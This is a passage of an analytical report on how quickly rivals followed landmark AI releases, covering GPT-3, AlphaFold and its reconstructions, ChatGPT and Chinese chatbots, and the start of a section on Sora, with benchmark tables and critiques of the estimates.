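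Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it published in April 2022. Once Google had decided to compete, it went well past GPT-3 in a single step. By February 2022 the scaling approach had become common enough that *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) listed GPT-3, Gopher and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia as examples of one technique.

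### How much time GPT-3 saved its rivals

Cottier first considers how early GPT-3 was, using three methods to estimate when someone in early 2020 would have expected such a model. If the field had expected one only much later, GPT-3 probably led others to build similar models sooner.

| Method | How early GPT-3 was | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| Upper range of that growth | 2 months | 50% |
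| One researcher's opinion | 12 months | 20% |

For the first method he extended the trend in training compute until it reached GPT-3's level. This gave 9 to 75 months depending on which models he included, with a weighted average of about 25. But the trend describes a typical notable model, and GPT-3 used an exceptional amount of compute. Models using ten times the trend's compute were fairly common, so for the second method he calculated when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That date was late July 2020, which gave a figure of about 2 months. The third figure, 12 months, comes from a researcher at an AI safety laboratory who said offhand that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. The weighted average of the three figures is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9, or about 11 months.

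Cottier's 90% interval for this, 5 to 17 months, is surely too narrow. It excludes two of the three estimates that went into it, including the one he gave half the weight. He allowed each method an error of 10 months either way, and averaging shrinks that to about 6 months only if the errors are independent. The first two methods use the same data and trend, and he acknowledges that this should make the interval wider.

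He then uses the 11 months to estimate how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google. He lowers the figure to six months, partly because Turc wasn't surprised by GPT-3 and partly because the big laboratories had been taking more interest in language models since 2018. He widens the range to 1–18 months because he had "almost no knowledge" of what the two companies had been planning. He reuses the six months as his estimate of how long the field would have waited for GPT-3 or the scaling laws if OpenAI had published neither, so the two estimates don't support each other.

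Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of DeepMind's Gopher paper, gave Cottier the best inside evidence. He said that DeepMind had already begun scaling up language models for AI safety research soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, but that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". This suggests that DeepMind's work began in parallel and that GPT-3 had a real effect on it, though the size of that effect is unknown.

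The early start doesn't clearly show that DeepMind acted independently, either. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, the month Irving moved. Irving didn't make clear whether the push came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, the paper or the publicity that followed. The dates don't settle the question, because OpenAI and Meta each took about three months to go from starting a project to having a trained model. At that pace, DeepMind could have started Gopher from scratch after reading the paper and still finished by December.

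There is better evidence that nobody else was about to announce a similar model. No other developer publicised one until Naver did in May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper. A laboratory with a similar model nearly ready would probably have published some version of it within six months, even if it first added something to make the result look new.

This is thin evidence for a numerical estimate. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted around 30 experts, but for the six-month estimate he relied on comments from just three people with experience of large language models. He also warns that his database is incomplete and doesn't always draw on the most reliable sources.

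Using a single figure for both companies is also questionable. DeepMind was already enlarging its models, so GPT-3 may have saved it only a month or two. Google seems to have been paying less attention, so six months could easily be too low an estimate for it.

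## AlphaFold: protein structure prediction rebuilt from a conference talk

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, on 30 November 2020, but published the paper and code only on 15 July 2021. Until then, rivals had only its test results and a short talk on its design, whereas OpenAI's rivals could read how GPT-3 worked as soon as they learned it existed. In the seven and a half months between DeepMind's announcement and its paper, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built its own program, RoseTTAFold, starting from the ideas in the talk. This is close to a natural experiment on how much a demonstration helps rivals who don't have the full method.

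### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years. In 2020 biologists had the amino-acid sequences of about 180 million proteins but the shapes of only about 170,000, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). Researchers therefore wanted a program that could work out the shape from the sequence alone.

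Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested such programs in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers pick proteins whose shapes laboratories have just determined, or soon will, but have not yet made public, so no entrant can have trained its program on the answers. Entrants typically get the sequences and have three weeks to return their predictions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains.

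The main score, the global distance test (GDT), is roughly the percentage of amino acids that the program places close enough to their true positions. The organisers informally regard 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. At CASP14, the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 in the hardest category. It scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020).

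AlphaFold 2 was much more accurate than the other methods. DeepMind's eventual paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in backbone position, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Other groups often got the overall fold right but not the exact positions. An assessor commented in slides for CASP (2020) that AlphaFold 2's advantage seemed to be "all about the details". On one coronavirus protein, another group's model had the correct fold but scored 42.9, while AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0.

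### What Baker's group took from the talk

Baker's group had come second. In Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*, Minkyung Baek, the postdoctoral researcher who led the work on RoseTTAFold, recalled her reaction to DeepMind's announcement: "It felt like I just lost my job."

DeepMind had at least revealed that the job didn't need enormous resources. It had trained AlphaFold 2 on public data, using the equivalent of roughly 100 to 200 graphics processors (GPUs) for a few weeks. That was still a lot for a university, but far less of a barrier than the compute for GPT-3. The talk added an outline of the design, from which Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas:

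1. Start from the raw alignment. Structure prediction programs line up a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, because positions that tend to change together are often close together in the folded shape. Earlier programs reduced this alignment to statistics first. AlphaFold 2's network took the alignment itself as input.
2. Use attention, the mechanism behind language models such as GPT-3, in place of convolution, which mainly combines information from neighbouring positions. Attention is better at linking amino acids that are far apart in the chain.
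3. Work on two tracks, one for the alignment and one for a map of the distances between all pairs of amino acids, and keep passing information between them.
4. Refine the positions of the atoms directly, instead of refining the distance map, with a network whose output rotates when its input does. Such a network doesn't have to learn the same shape again in every orientation.
5. Train everything together ("end to end"), so that errors in the final atomic positions correct every earlier stage.

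Baek's group learned from this which parts to use but not how to connect them. With no published method to follow, they tried many ways of passing information between the parts. The first version they got to work was a two-track network, which was considerably better than trRosetta, the program they had used in the contest.

The RoseTTAFold team understood AlphaFold 2 to process three-dimensional positions only after it had finished with the alignment and the distance map. They instead added a third track for the positions, so that all three kinds of information could influence one another throughout. The three-track network beat their two-track one with identical training data and similar attention layers, which is good evidence that the third track itself helped. Because its design was different, RoseTTAFold was not a replication of AlphaFold 2.

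The RoseTTAFold researchers didn't have enough GPU memory to train their network on large proteins whole, so they trained it on pieces, each made of two separate stretches of the chain totalling 260 amino acids. To predict the structure of a whole protein, they averaged the predictions for many pieces. This was more accurate than predicting the whole protein at once.

Baek and colleagues gained less from end-to-end training than AlphaFold 2's developers did. One version of RoseTTAFold produced the final positions directly, as AlphaFold 2 did, and another passed the network's predicted distances and orientations to pyRosetta, an existing modelling program. The pyRosetta version was more accurate. The researchers attribute this to limited computer memory and to the direct version leaving out side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone.

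### How close RoseTTAFold came

On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold clearly beat every leading entry except AlphaFold 2. Its average error was 2.6 ångströms on its higher-confidence predictions, while DeepMind reported an average error of about 1.6 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 over all the proteins. The two groups may have calculated error slightly differently, so these figures are only a rough guide to the gap.

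By then the contest was over, so this was not a blind test. The blind evidence comes from CAMEO, a continuous contest for automated prediction servers. RoseTTAFold outperformed all the other servers there on 69 medium and hard proteins between 15 May and 19 June 2021, but Baek and colleagues do not name AlphaFold 2 among the competitors.

RoseTTAFold was therefore working within five and a half months of DeepMind's announcement. But DeepMind had made its contest predictions between May and July 2020, so its actual head start was more like ten to twelve months. UW Medicine's press release, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, claimed that the group had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. That is fair if "largely" is read as a real qualification, since RoseTTAFold still did not match AlphaFold 2.

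Baek and colleagues suggested that the shortfall might come from the smaller networks their hardware allowed, differences in design or training objective, or the amount of computing DeepMind used for each prediction. DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single protein, while RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one GPU, after an hour and a half of database searches. The extra computing now looks like a poor explanation. AlphaFold 2 ran its network repeatedly on different samples of the alignment, but Jumper and colleagues later found that leaving out this repetition made predictions eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

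Two techniques in DeepMind's paper are more likely explanations, and neither is among the five ideas that Baek's group listed. In "recycling", AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back through the same network several times to refine it, and is trained to do so. In "self-distillation", a trained network predicts the structures of about 350,000 proteins, and the developers train a new network on a mixture of the confident predictions and real structures. Jumper and colleagues report that both techniques improved accuracy considerably. Baek's group had tried feeding predicted structures back into RoseTTAFold, which sometimes gave better models, but the group couldn't reliably tell which models were better. Baek's slides for the 2022 contest show recycling as part of RoseTTAFold2.

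### How much time the talk saved

Baker's group entered the 2020 contest with trRosetta, then spent the following months working on a network built around the ideas from DeepMind's talk. This change of plan suggests that DeepMind's demonstration prompted the work. According to GeekWire, Baek told Science that "our work is really based on their advances".

It's much harder to say when the group would have got there alone. The field was improving anyway. The runner-up in 2020 did better than the 2018 winner, an earlier version of AlphaFold, and researchers had begun to apply attention to protein sequences. But the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, judged that the 2018 result had been within the usual expectations of academic progress and that the 2020 result was "very, very different". Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate, said in DeepMind's announcement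 that it had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. His remark shows how surprised people were but doesn't establish how far rivals had got, and a company is unlikely to quote sceptics in its own announcement. Still, it seems more plausible that the group saved years than months.

Baker's group was also unusually well placed to use the talk because it had the second-best method, its own modelling software and people who could design new networks. In a July 2021 news report that Portside reposted, Jinbo Xu, who also works on structure prediction, said, "We don't have any deep-learning engineers in our lab." A group like his might have been unable to do much with the same talk.

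### Rebuilding what DeepMind left out

From July 2021 anyone could run AlphaFold 2, but DeepMind had not released the training code or the prepared training data. Researchers who wanted to retrain the model or study how it learned had to recreate both. The OpenFold Consortium did so and called its version OpenFold.

DeepMind's paper and its supplement described the training procedure in detail, so the OpenFold team had to turn that description into working software and rebuild the data. Producing the alignments was a large part of the work. The team published 5 million of them, which saves other groups millions of hours of processor time, according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*.

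The team then tested the result by going through the full training procedure on 44 of Nvidia's A100 chips, as *OpenProteinSet* describes. On 90 protein domains (compact sections of proteins) from the 2022 contest, OpenFold's mean score was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6. The uncertainty on each figure is about five points either way, and OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of the domains. (Both scores are far below 92.4 because these were different proteins, and the figures are means rather than medians.)

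OpenFold is much closer to a true replication than RoseTTAFold was, but it learned partly from AlphaFold 2's own outputs. Self-distillation needs a trained network to make the first round of predictions, and training one from scratch was too expensive, so the team used DeepMind's released parameters. OpenFold also trained on structures published up to December 2021, while the cut-off described in DeepMind's paper is April 2018.

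The test proteins came from the 2022 contest, so the team can't have made this comparison until about a year after DeepMind's release, although OpenFold may have been working sooner. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* later used OpenFold's list of 132,000 protein chains to check which structures AlphaFold 2 had probably seen in training, because DeepMind had not released its own list.

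### AlphaFold 3: a description without the code

In May 2024 DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It produces a structure by diffusion, starting from random atomic positions and removing the noise step by step. DeepMind described the method in detail but at first released no code, so groups trying to reproduce it had more information than Baek's group had in 2020 but less than the OpenFold team had in 2021.

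| Follower | Released | Time since AlphaFold 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1, from the company Chai Discovery | 9 September 2024 | 4 months | 77% on PoseBusters, comparable to AlphaFold 3 |
| Boltz-1, from a team led at MIT | November 2024 | 6 months | AlphaFold 3's level, by its developers' account |
| Boltz-2, its successor | June 2025 | 13 months | Better than Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3 |

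PoseBusters measures how often a model puts a small molecule in the right place on a protein. The Chai-1 figure comes from McKay's *Chai Discovery Releases Powerful New Open AI Model for Molecular Structure Prediction*. For comparison, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which Baker's group built for the same range of molecules without diffusion, scored 42% in similar tests, according to *Beyond rigid docking*. That fits the idea that DeepMind's description helped followers, although the models probably differed in more than their use of diffusion.

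The developers also differed in how much they released. Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) offered the parameters and the code for running the model. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues' *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (2024) promised the training code and data as well, so others would not have to reconstruct them as OpenFold had.

Outsiders could not compare the models fairly at first because they did not have AlphaFold 3. DeepMind released the model's parameters later in 2024 to researchers who asked for them, and a review of the Chai-1 paper on PREreview then called for head-to-head tests. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* (2026) reports that on a later benchmark called FoldBench, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target 47.9% of the time, significantly ahead of the other models. *Analysing open-source protein folding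 models for nanobody binding prediction* (July 2026) still places Boltz-2 slightly below AlphaFold 3 in accuracy. Chai-1 matched AlphaFold 3 in four months on one well-known test, but the followers were still behind on antibodies.

By then some followers were also pursuing a different goal. *Boltz-2* describes the model's main advance as predicting how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which is very important in drug design.

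### What the talk, the paper and the code each contributed

The talk was probably more useful to a strong rival than the code. It gave Baker's group a direction, and the group had outperformed every older method before DeepMind released any software. The 2021 paper then supplied techniques the group had missed or couldn't get to work, such as recycling.

AlphaFold 3 suggests that rivals can reproduce most of a system from a detailed description without its code, but the description doesn't fully explain why Chai-1 came out only four months later. Chai-1's developers could also use AlphaFold 2's published code and OpenFold, neither of which was available to Baek's group in 2020. The release dates don't show when the Chai-1 and Boltz-1 teams started, so they may have done some of the work in parallel with AlphaFold 3.

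The code mattered most to people who didn't want to build a rival, such as biologists, who could run AlphaFold 2 on the proteins they studied from July 2021. Its release also made rebuilding the system much less urgent, which may be one reason OpenFold took longer than RoseTTAFold despite having much more to work from.

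## ChatGPT and the wave of Chinese chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with an account. It had more than a million users within a week, according to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022). Zhipu AI and Baidu launched Chinese rivals the following March, 104 and 106 days after ChatGPT's release. David Baker's group had taken longer to build RoseTTAFold, but it had only a talk to work from. ChatGPT's rivals had more to work from, because OpenAI had published most of the method in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

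### The recipe OpenAI had already published

A base model continues text, which isn't the same as doing what someone asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story assignments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The method had three steps:

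1. Contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 trains on them until it answers in the same manner.
2. The model writes between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
3. The first model answers about 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

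The reward model gives each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point advantage gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. In the third step, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from how it had behaved after the first step, because a model can otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

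All this took far fewer resources than building the base model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, under 2% of GPT-3's training compute. Yet people preferred that model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

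A rival with a base model as good as GPT-3 could therefore afford to do the same. The prompts were harder to copy because most came from people already using OpenAI's models, and over 96% of the data was in English.

### What Chinese developers already had

By the summer of 2022, at least three Chinese groups had each trained a model of roughly GPT-3's size. One of these models, PanGu-α, fell short of GPT-3. Its developers trained it on 2,048 Huawei Ascend chips, according to *PanGu-α* (2021).

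*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) described Baidu's 260-billion-parameter model and noted that users struggled to control what models like GPT-3 wrote. Baidu was already working on this problem, which InstructGPT addressed three months later. Rather than have people rank the model's answers, Baidu labelled training text by genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length, so that users could specify these when they requested text.

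The third model, GLM-130B, came from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, and was the most useful to other developers because anyone could download it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) reported in *GLM-130B* that they trained the 130-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, about half of them Chinese. The usual rule of thumb, 6 FLOP per parameter per token, gives 6 × 130 billion × 400 billion = 3.12 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly GPT-3's training compute. The model did better than GPT-3 on a wide range of English tests and clearly better than ERNIE 3.0 Titan on Chinese ones. Its developers made these comparisons themselves, but Stanford's independent HELM evaluation also put it level with GPT-3 in November 2022.

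From August 2022, a Chinese company could download a base model at GPT-3's level and read how to turn such a model into an assistant, but the Chinese chatbots that drew wide attention came only after ChatGPT.

### Did ChatGPT reveal anything except demand?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few of its components were new. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI converted the older InstructGPT data into dialogue. The base model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022.

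On the Monday of the week it released ChatGPT, OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, a model for software developers that also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, VentureBeat reported. The two models allow a rough comparison, and ChatGPT, the one with a free chat window, drew a million people within days. Other companies also had working chatbots. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022) mentions DeepMind's Sparrow, which had also learned from human feedback, and Google's LaMDA, which one of the company's researchers had come to believe was sentient. Google evidently knew before ChatGPT that a language model could hold a conversation, but it showed its public answer, Bard, only after ChatGPT had found its audience.

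This makes a good case that ChatGPT mainly revealed demand, but I would not push it as far as "only demand".

The InstructGPT paper gave little hint that people would want a conversational format. Chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts in its main sample, while almost half asked the model to generate a piece of text. Rivals could follow the paper for the last stage of training, but ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a better base model than GPT-3, and OpenAI did not explain how it had made GPT-3.5.

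Zhipu and Baidu, the two fastest Chinese followers, gave different accounts of what ChatGPT changed. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *ChatGLM*, Zhipu's history of its own models, that the company had already begun training GLM-130B to follow instructions, and that ChatGPT "further motivated" it to add human-written answers and feedback. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said his company's chatbot was the result of years of effort but admitted that it wasn't perfect. He said he unveiled it anyway because "the market demands it" (Inquirer Technology, *China's answer to ChatGPT?*). ChatGPT seems to have brought Baidu's announcement forward more than it sped up the engineering.

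### The followers of 2023

| Chatbot | Developer | First shown | Time after ChatGPT | Early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Google | Before 16 March 2023 | Under 106 days | – |
| ChatGLM | Zhipu and Tsinghua | 14 March 2023 | 104 days | Website, with a small version to download |
| Ernie Bot | Baidu | 16 March 2023 | 106 days | By invitation |
| MOSS | Fudan University | By July 2023 | 8 months at most | Free download |
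| SparkDesk | iFlytek | By July 2023 | 8 months at most | Limited |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | By July 2023 | 8 months at most | Paid or trial service for developers |
| Qwen | Alibaba | By October 2023 | 11 months at most | Free download |

The dates marked "by" are those of papers that discuss or test the models, so these chatbots may have appeared months earlier.

Ernie Bot's announcement date is an incomplete measure of Baidu's progress. Li presented the chatbot with slides and recorded video instead of a live demonstration. DigiTimes reported that Baidu showed five abilities but that only literary writing, business copywriting and algebra would be available, not Chinese culture or the generation of images, speech and video. Caixin Global (2023) reported that a select group could use the chatbot that day and that Li gave no timetable for everyone else.

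Investors were disappointed, and Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% before recovering somewhat. Semafor blamed the recorded video and contrasted it with live demonstrations by Google and Microsoft. However, Feng and Pan (2023) wrote in *Baidu unveils China’s answer to ChatGPT with no live preview* that those two companies had also avoided live demonstrations. Business customers were keener, and Baidu said that 30,000 companies applied to test the service within an hour (TechNode, 2023).

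Later that month, people still needed an invitation code to use Ernie Bot. Tests in Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* found that its Chinese was good, but that it made factual errors and avoided political questions. As late as July, researchers running a public site for comparing Chinese chatbots could not include Ernie Bot, SparkDesk or a chatbot from the security company 360, because access was too limited.

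Zhipu was more open, putting its 130-billion-parameter chatbot on a website and releasing the parameters of a much smaller one, ChatGLM-6B, on the same day. The small model drew far more attention than the company had expected. Downloads of Zhipu's open models passed 10 million during 2023.

Many other developers joined in. The evaluation project *CLEVA* (2023) had covered 23 Chinese models by August, and new companies such as Baichuan and 01.AI were soon releasing their own. Such a count exaggerates how many developers had reproduced ChatGPT's technology, because some had further trained LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, on Chinese text or conversations. This was quick but didn't necessarily produce a good chatbot.

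### When the quality caught up

In the first half of 2023, *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues) tested models on 13,948 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, ranging from middle-school chemistry to the qualifying exam for doctors. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4% |
| ChatGPT | 51.0% |
| GLM-130B | 44.0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 38.9% |
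| MOSS | 33.1% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-13B, built on LLaMA | 30.9% |

ChatGPT beat every Chinese model in the test, even though the test was in Chinese. On the hardest subjects, such as advanced mathematics and college physics, most models did little better than guessing. The results don't include Ernie Bot or the chatbots from Alibaba and iFlytek because the researchers weren't authorised to test them and publish the results. Outsiders therefore had no easy way to check any claims those companies made about quality.

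Exam scores also poorly predicted how well a chatbot answers ordinary requests. *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested models in July 2023 on 300 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 compared every answer with ChatGPT's and picked the better one or declared a tie. The figures below show the percentage of comparisons each model won or tied.

| Model | First question | Follow-up | Overall |
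|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Claude-instant, from the American company Anthropic | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MiniMax | 65 | 47 | 58 |
| Ernie Bot | 57 | 42 | 50 |
| SparkDesk | 60 | 33 | 49 |
| ChatGLM-130B | 51 | 30 | 42 |
| MOSS | 27 | 15 | 21 |

Ties count in a model's favour, so one as good as ChatGPT would score above 50. If the two tied a fifth of the time, for example, each would win 40% of the comparisons and the model would score 60. By that standard, MiniMax was close to ChatGPT overall and Ernie Bot was somewhat behind.

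The models differed much more on the follow-up questions. GPT-4 and Claude-instant did as well on these as on the first questions, while every Chinese chatbot in the table did considerably worse. SparkDesk's score fell from 60 to 33. Four months after the first launches, the Chinese chatbots could often answer a single question about as well as ChatGPT, but they had trouble keeping up a conversation, the kind of use ChatGPT had made popular.

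The same researchers also converted the first questions to multiple choice. Six of the eight Chinese models scored within two percentage points of one another on these, even though their results on open questions ranged from 22 to 50. A company's accurate report of its multiple-choice results could therefore have given a misleading idea of its chatbot.

As a judge, GPT-4 may have favoured the style of ChatGPT, another OpenAI product, even though Xu and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters. Such a bias is less likely to explain the drop between first and follow-up questions, since it would have affected both.

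Zhipu's results show why self-reported scores should be read with care. On 25 June 2023 the company's new ChatGLM2 went to the top of C-Eval's public ranking with 71.1%, above GPT-4, according to a blog's copy of the *Leaderboard*. Zhipu and Tsinghua had submitted that score, whereas the C-Eval team had tested GPT-4 itself. A month later, in the SuperCLUE tests, the small version of ChatGLM2 won or tied only 37% of its comparisons with ChatGPT. The larger version may have been much better, but beating GPT-4 on one exam clearly didn't prove that Zhipu had caught up with OpenAI.

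Companies also sometimes report lower scores for their own models than outside testers do. The C-Eval team measured ChatGLM-6B at 38.9% on its benchmark, but Zhipu reported only 23.7% a year later, presumably because the two used different prompts or settings. Gaps of a few points between scores from different sources therefore mean very little.

By the end of 2023 the best Chinese chatbots had probably caught up with ChatGPT in Chinese. On *AlignBench* (2023), a test of open-ended Chinese questions published that November, Zhipu's best model scored 6.24 and a June 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT scored 6.08. The margin is small, and Zhipu's own team helped develop the test. *E-EVAL* (2024), a test of Chinese school questions published in January, provides better evidence. Alibaba's Qwen-72B came first and Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 second, with GPT-4 fifth and ChatGPT eleventh. However,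 these were exam questions, and the test favoured models with plenty of Chinese in their training data.

The first Chinese products came out about three and a half months after ChatGPT, and roughly a year after the InstructGPT paper. Chinese chatbots took roughly a year from ChatGPT's release to match it in Chinese. They may have matched the November 2022 version sooner, because the later tests compared them with an updated ChatGPT.

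### What the followers still had to do

Zhipu knew how OpenAI had trained InstructGPT but had none of its examples, so the people building Zhipu's first chatbots wrote most of the example answers themselves. ChatGLM-6B relied mostly on imitating such answers, the first of InstructGPT's three steps, while the company was still learning to use human feedback effectively. Zeng and colleagues later concluded that prompts from real people were vital and that templates or model-written text could not replace them. OpenAI had been collecting such prompts from its customers since before ChatGPT existed. A follower without users could get them only by buying them or releasing a product, which was a good reason to release an imperfect chatbot early.

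Fudan's team trained MOSS on over 1.1 million rounds of dialogue, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Radiology Natural Language Processing* (2023), but MOSS still lost about four-fifths of its comparisons with ChatGPT. Its base model had 16 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.

Better base models needed much more text. GLM-130B was trained on 400 billion tokens. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) records that by the autumn of 2023 Baichuan was using 2.6 trillion tokens for its second generation of models and Alibaba up to 3 trillion for Qwen. Baichuan's larger model had only 13 billion parameters, so training it took about 6 × 13 billion × 2.6 trillion = 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That was about two-thirds of the compute used to train GLM-130B, and because the model was a tenth of the size, it needed much less compute to run.

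The quickest improvement came from repeated attempts with small models. Zhipu released three generations of its six-billion-parameter chatbot between March and October 2023, training each from scratch. On a test of school arithmetic problems, the first scored 1.5%, the second 25.9% and the base version of the third 72.3%. Zhipu reported these figures itself, but test settings are unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The first generation had the form of a chatbot but very little of the ability that made ChatGPT useful.

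Chips limited how often a developer could try to train a large model. Zhipu had 768 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 60 days to train GLM-130B, after more than 30 failed trials and months of working out why training kept becoming unstable. It finished in July 2022, before American export controls cut off sales of the A100 to China. A company starting in 2023 could learn from Zhipu's published training notes, but it couldn't buy the same chips as easily. Developers could get around this limit by training small models. Training ChatGLM-6B on about a trillion tokens took roughly 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-3's compute.

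A popular chatbot also needs chips every time someone sends it a message. Zhipu had given its model 130 billion parameters so that it would fit on one server with eight A100s. It then compressed the parameters to four bits each, which let the model run on four high-end gaming cards with almost no loss of accuracy. For ChatGLM2, it changed the design so that the model produced text 42% faster. A company with millions of users has to do this kind of work, most of which a laboratory can skip if it only wants to publish test scores.

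Chinese developers also had to control what their chatbots said about politics, and the published method for training InstructGPT was little help with this. Ouyang and colleagues had let the model carry out harmful requests and left refusals for later work. ChatGPT did refuse some requests, but OpenAI had chosen which ones based on its own concerns. Ernie Bot avoided political questions in March 2023, which suggests that Baidu had dealt with the problem before launch, perhaps bluntly. A Chinese service also had to cover different subjects from an American one. For example, the 52 subjects in the C-Eval benchmark include Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought.

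### Who was still competing in 2026

Most of the Chinese companies behind the well-known chatbots of 2023 still maintain their own models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists Baidu, Alibaba, iFlytek, SenseTime, MiniMax and Baichuan among those that do. Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, also maintains its own. 360 and 01.AI are not on the list, but Gul gives it only as a sample, so their absence is weak evidence that they stopped.

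Maintaining a family of models is much easier than leading the field. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. But companies could recover from a poor first chatbot, as Alibaba and Zhipu did by quickly improving theirs.

Being early gave them little protection from newcomers, either. A company that had sat out the rush of 2023 could still catch up if it could build a strong base model. DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, became far better known abroad than any of the chatbots of early 2023. The electronics company Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and the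 model reached OpenRouter's top three in June 2026, the month of its release.

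## Sora: a video generator matched before it was released

OpenAI showed Sora, a program that turns a written description into video, on 15 February 2024 and released it on 9 December. For almost ten months, rivals could watch clips OpenAI had chosen but couldn't give Sora their own prompts. Distillation is one of the possible explanations that make DeepSeek-R1's quick match hard to interpret, but it needs a great many outputs, so rivals couldn't have used it to copy Sora on any useful scale. AlphaFold's rivals had no access in late 2020 either, but only one university group followed closely, whereas about ten developers followed Sora.

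### What OpenAI disclosed

On the day it showed the clips, OpenAI also published a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). The report named the method, a diffusion transformer working on patches of space and time. Samples from successive stages of training showed that quality rose markedly with compute. OpenAI also found that training on videos in their original shape gave better framing than cropping them to squares, and that Sora followed prompts better because OpenAI had trained another model to write detailed captions for all its training videos.

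OpenAI left out "model and implementation details", and said nothing about the number of parameters, the source of the training videos or the amount of compute used. A rival therefore knew roughly what to build, but not how big to make it or what to train it on.

### How diffusion and patches work

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the developer takes a real image and mixes random noise into every number that describes it:

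noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when the mixture is almost pure noise. If a is 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. An original value of 0.5 and a noise value of −1 give 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The network has to estimate the −1 from the −0.2 and all the other noisy values. Training reduces the squared error of these estimates. To make a new image, the developer starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, with the written description as an extra input to guide the process.

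Patches let a transformer, the type of network behind language models, do this job. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, did it for images as follows:

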